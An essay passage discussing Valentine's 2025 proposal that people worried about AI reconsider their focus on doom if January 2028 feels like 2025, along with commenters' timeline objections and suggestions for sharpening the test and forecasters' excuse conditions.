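A community that believes a deadline is near can decide beforehand what it will do if the deadline passes. In June 2025, soon after *AI 2027* came out, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) asked people worried about AI to stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 "feels basically like it does today". Valentine compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level.

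The reasons were partly historical and partly psychological. Valentine's parents had lived through so many predicted catastrophes that they greeted each new one with "Yep. This again." Valentine accepted that AI posed a real problem, but suspected that some people's alarm came from old emotional pain, so the situation would seem to them to be getting worse whatever happened. For about two decades, the community's main strategy had been to frighten people into action. Valentine thought this exhausted the community's members and might have sped up AI development, for example by helping to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

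One commenter replied that 2028 was the wrong year. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short forecasts considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, and even the *AI 2027* team put more probability on 2029 than on 2027. About 80% of the recorded predictions implied a quiet 2028. Another commenter, whose median was 2030–2032, expected to feel in 2028 that only a few years were left, which is the feeling Valentine hoped to interrupt. Valentine had thought people were making predictions that events could soon prove wrong, but later conceded the point.

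The forecasts of late 2026 make the date much more useful than it was. Suppose a listener in June 2025 trusted two forecasters equally, one who gave a superhuman researcher a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic who gave it 10%. If it didn't arrive, trust in the first would fall only from 50% to 49%. Suppose the first forecaster now says 65%, roughly what "likely" might mean. A quiet 2027 would then cut that trust to 28%. This would be a serious loss of credibility, though not a refutation. (The percentages are illustrative.)

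Valentine expected people to say by 2028 that timelines were "a little longer than we once thought" and that human-level AI was still just around the corner. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates did move later during 2025, but they moved earlier in 2026, and the forecasters cited METR's measurements as the reason. This is weak evidence against the idea that the alarm is only a self-reinforcing feeling, which could persist without such data. The community may still have been readier to accept alarming data than reassuring data.

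The test still needs to be revised. Valentine also described the trigger as seeing more signs of growing danger than of "actual manifest doom". That condition would probably hold in January 2028 even if every capability forecast came true, because a superhuman researcher that appeared in November 2027 might not have harmed anybody by then. In *AI 2027*, the killing happens in 2030. People who want to use the January 2028 date should therefore check then whether the superhuman researcher exists and whether progress is still twice as fast as it used to be, and set a later date for checking whether a catastrophe has happened.

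The forecasters should also say now what would excuse a missed prediction. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a company delays one model by three months in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the two sides will disagree about whether the delay was substantial, unless the forecasters have already said how long a pause would have to be, and at how many companies, to count. Valentine had foreseen a version of this problem, in which believers would credit the scenario's popularity if its events failed to happen.
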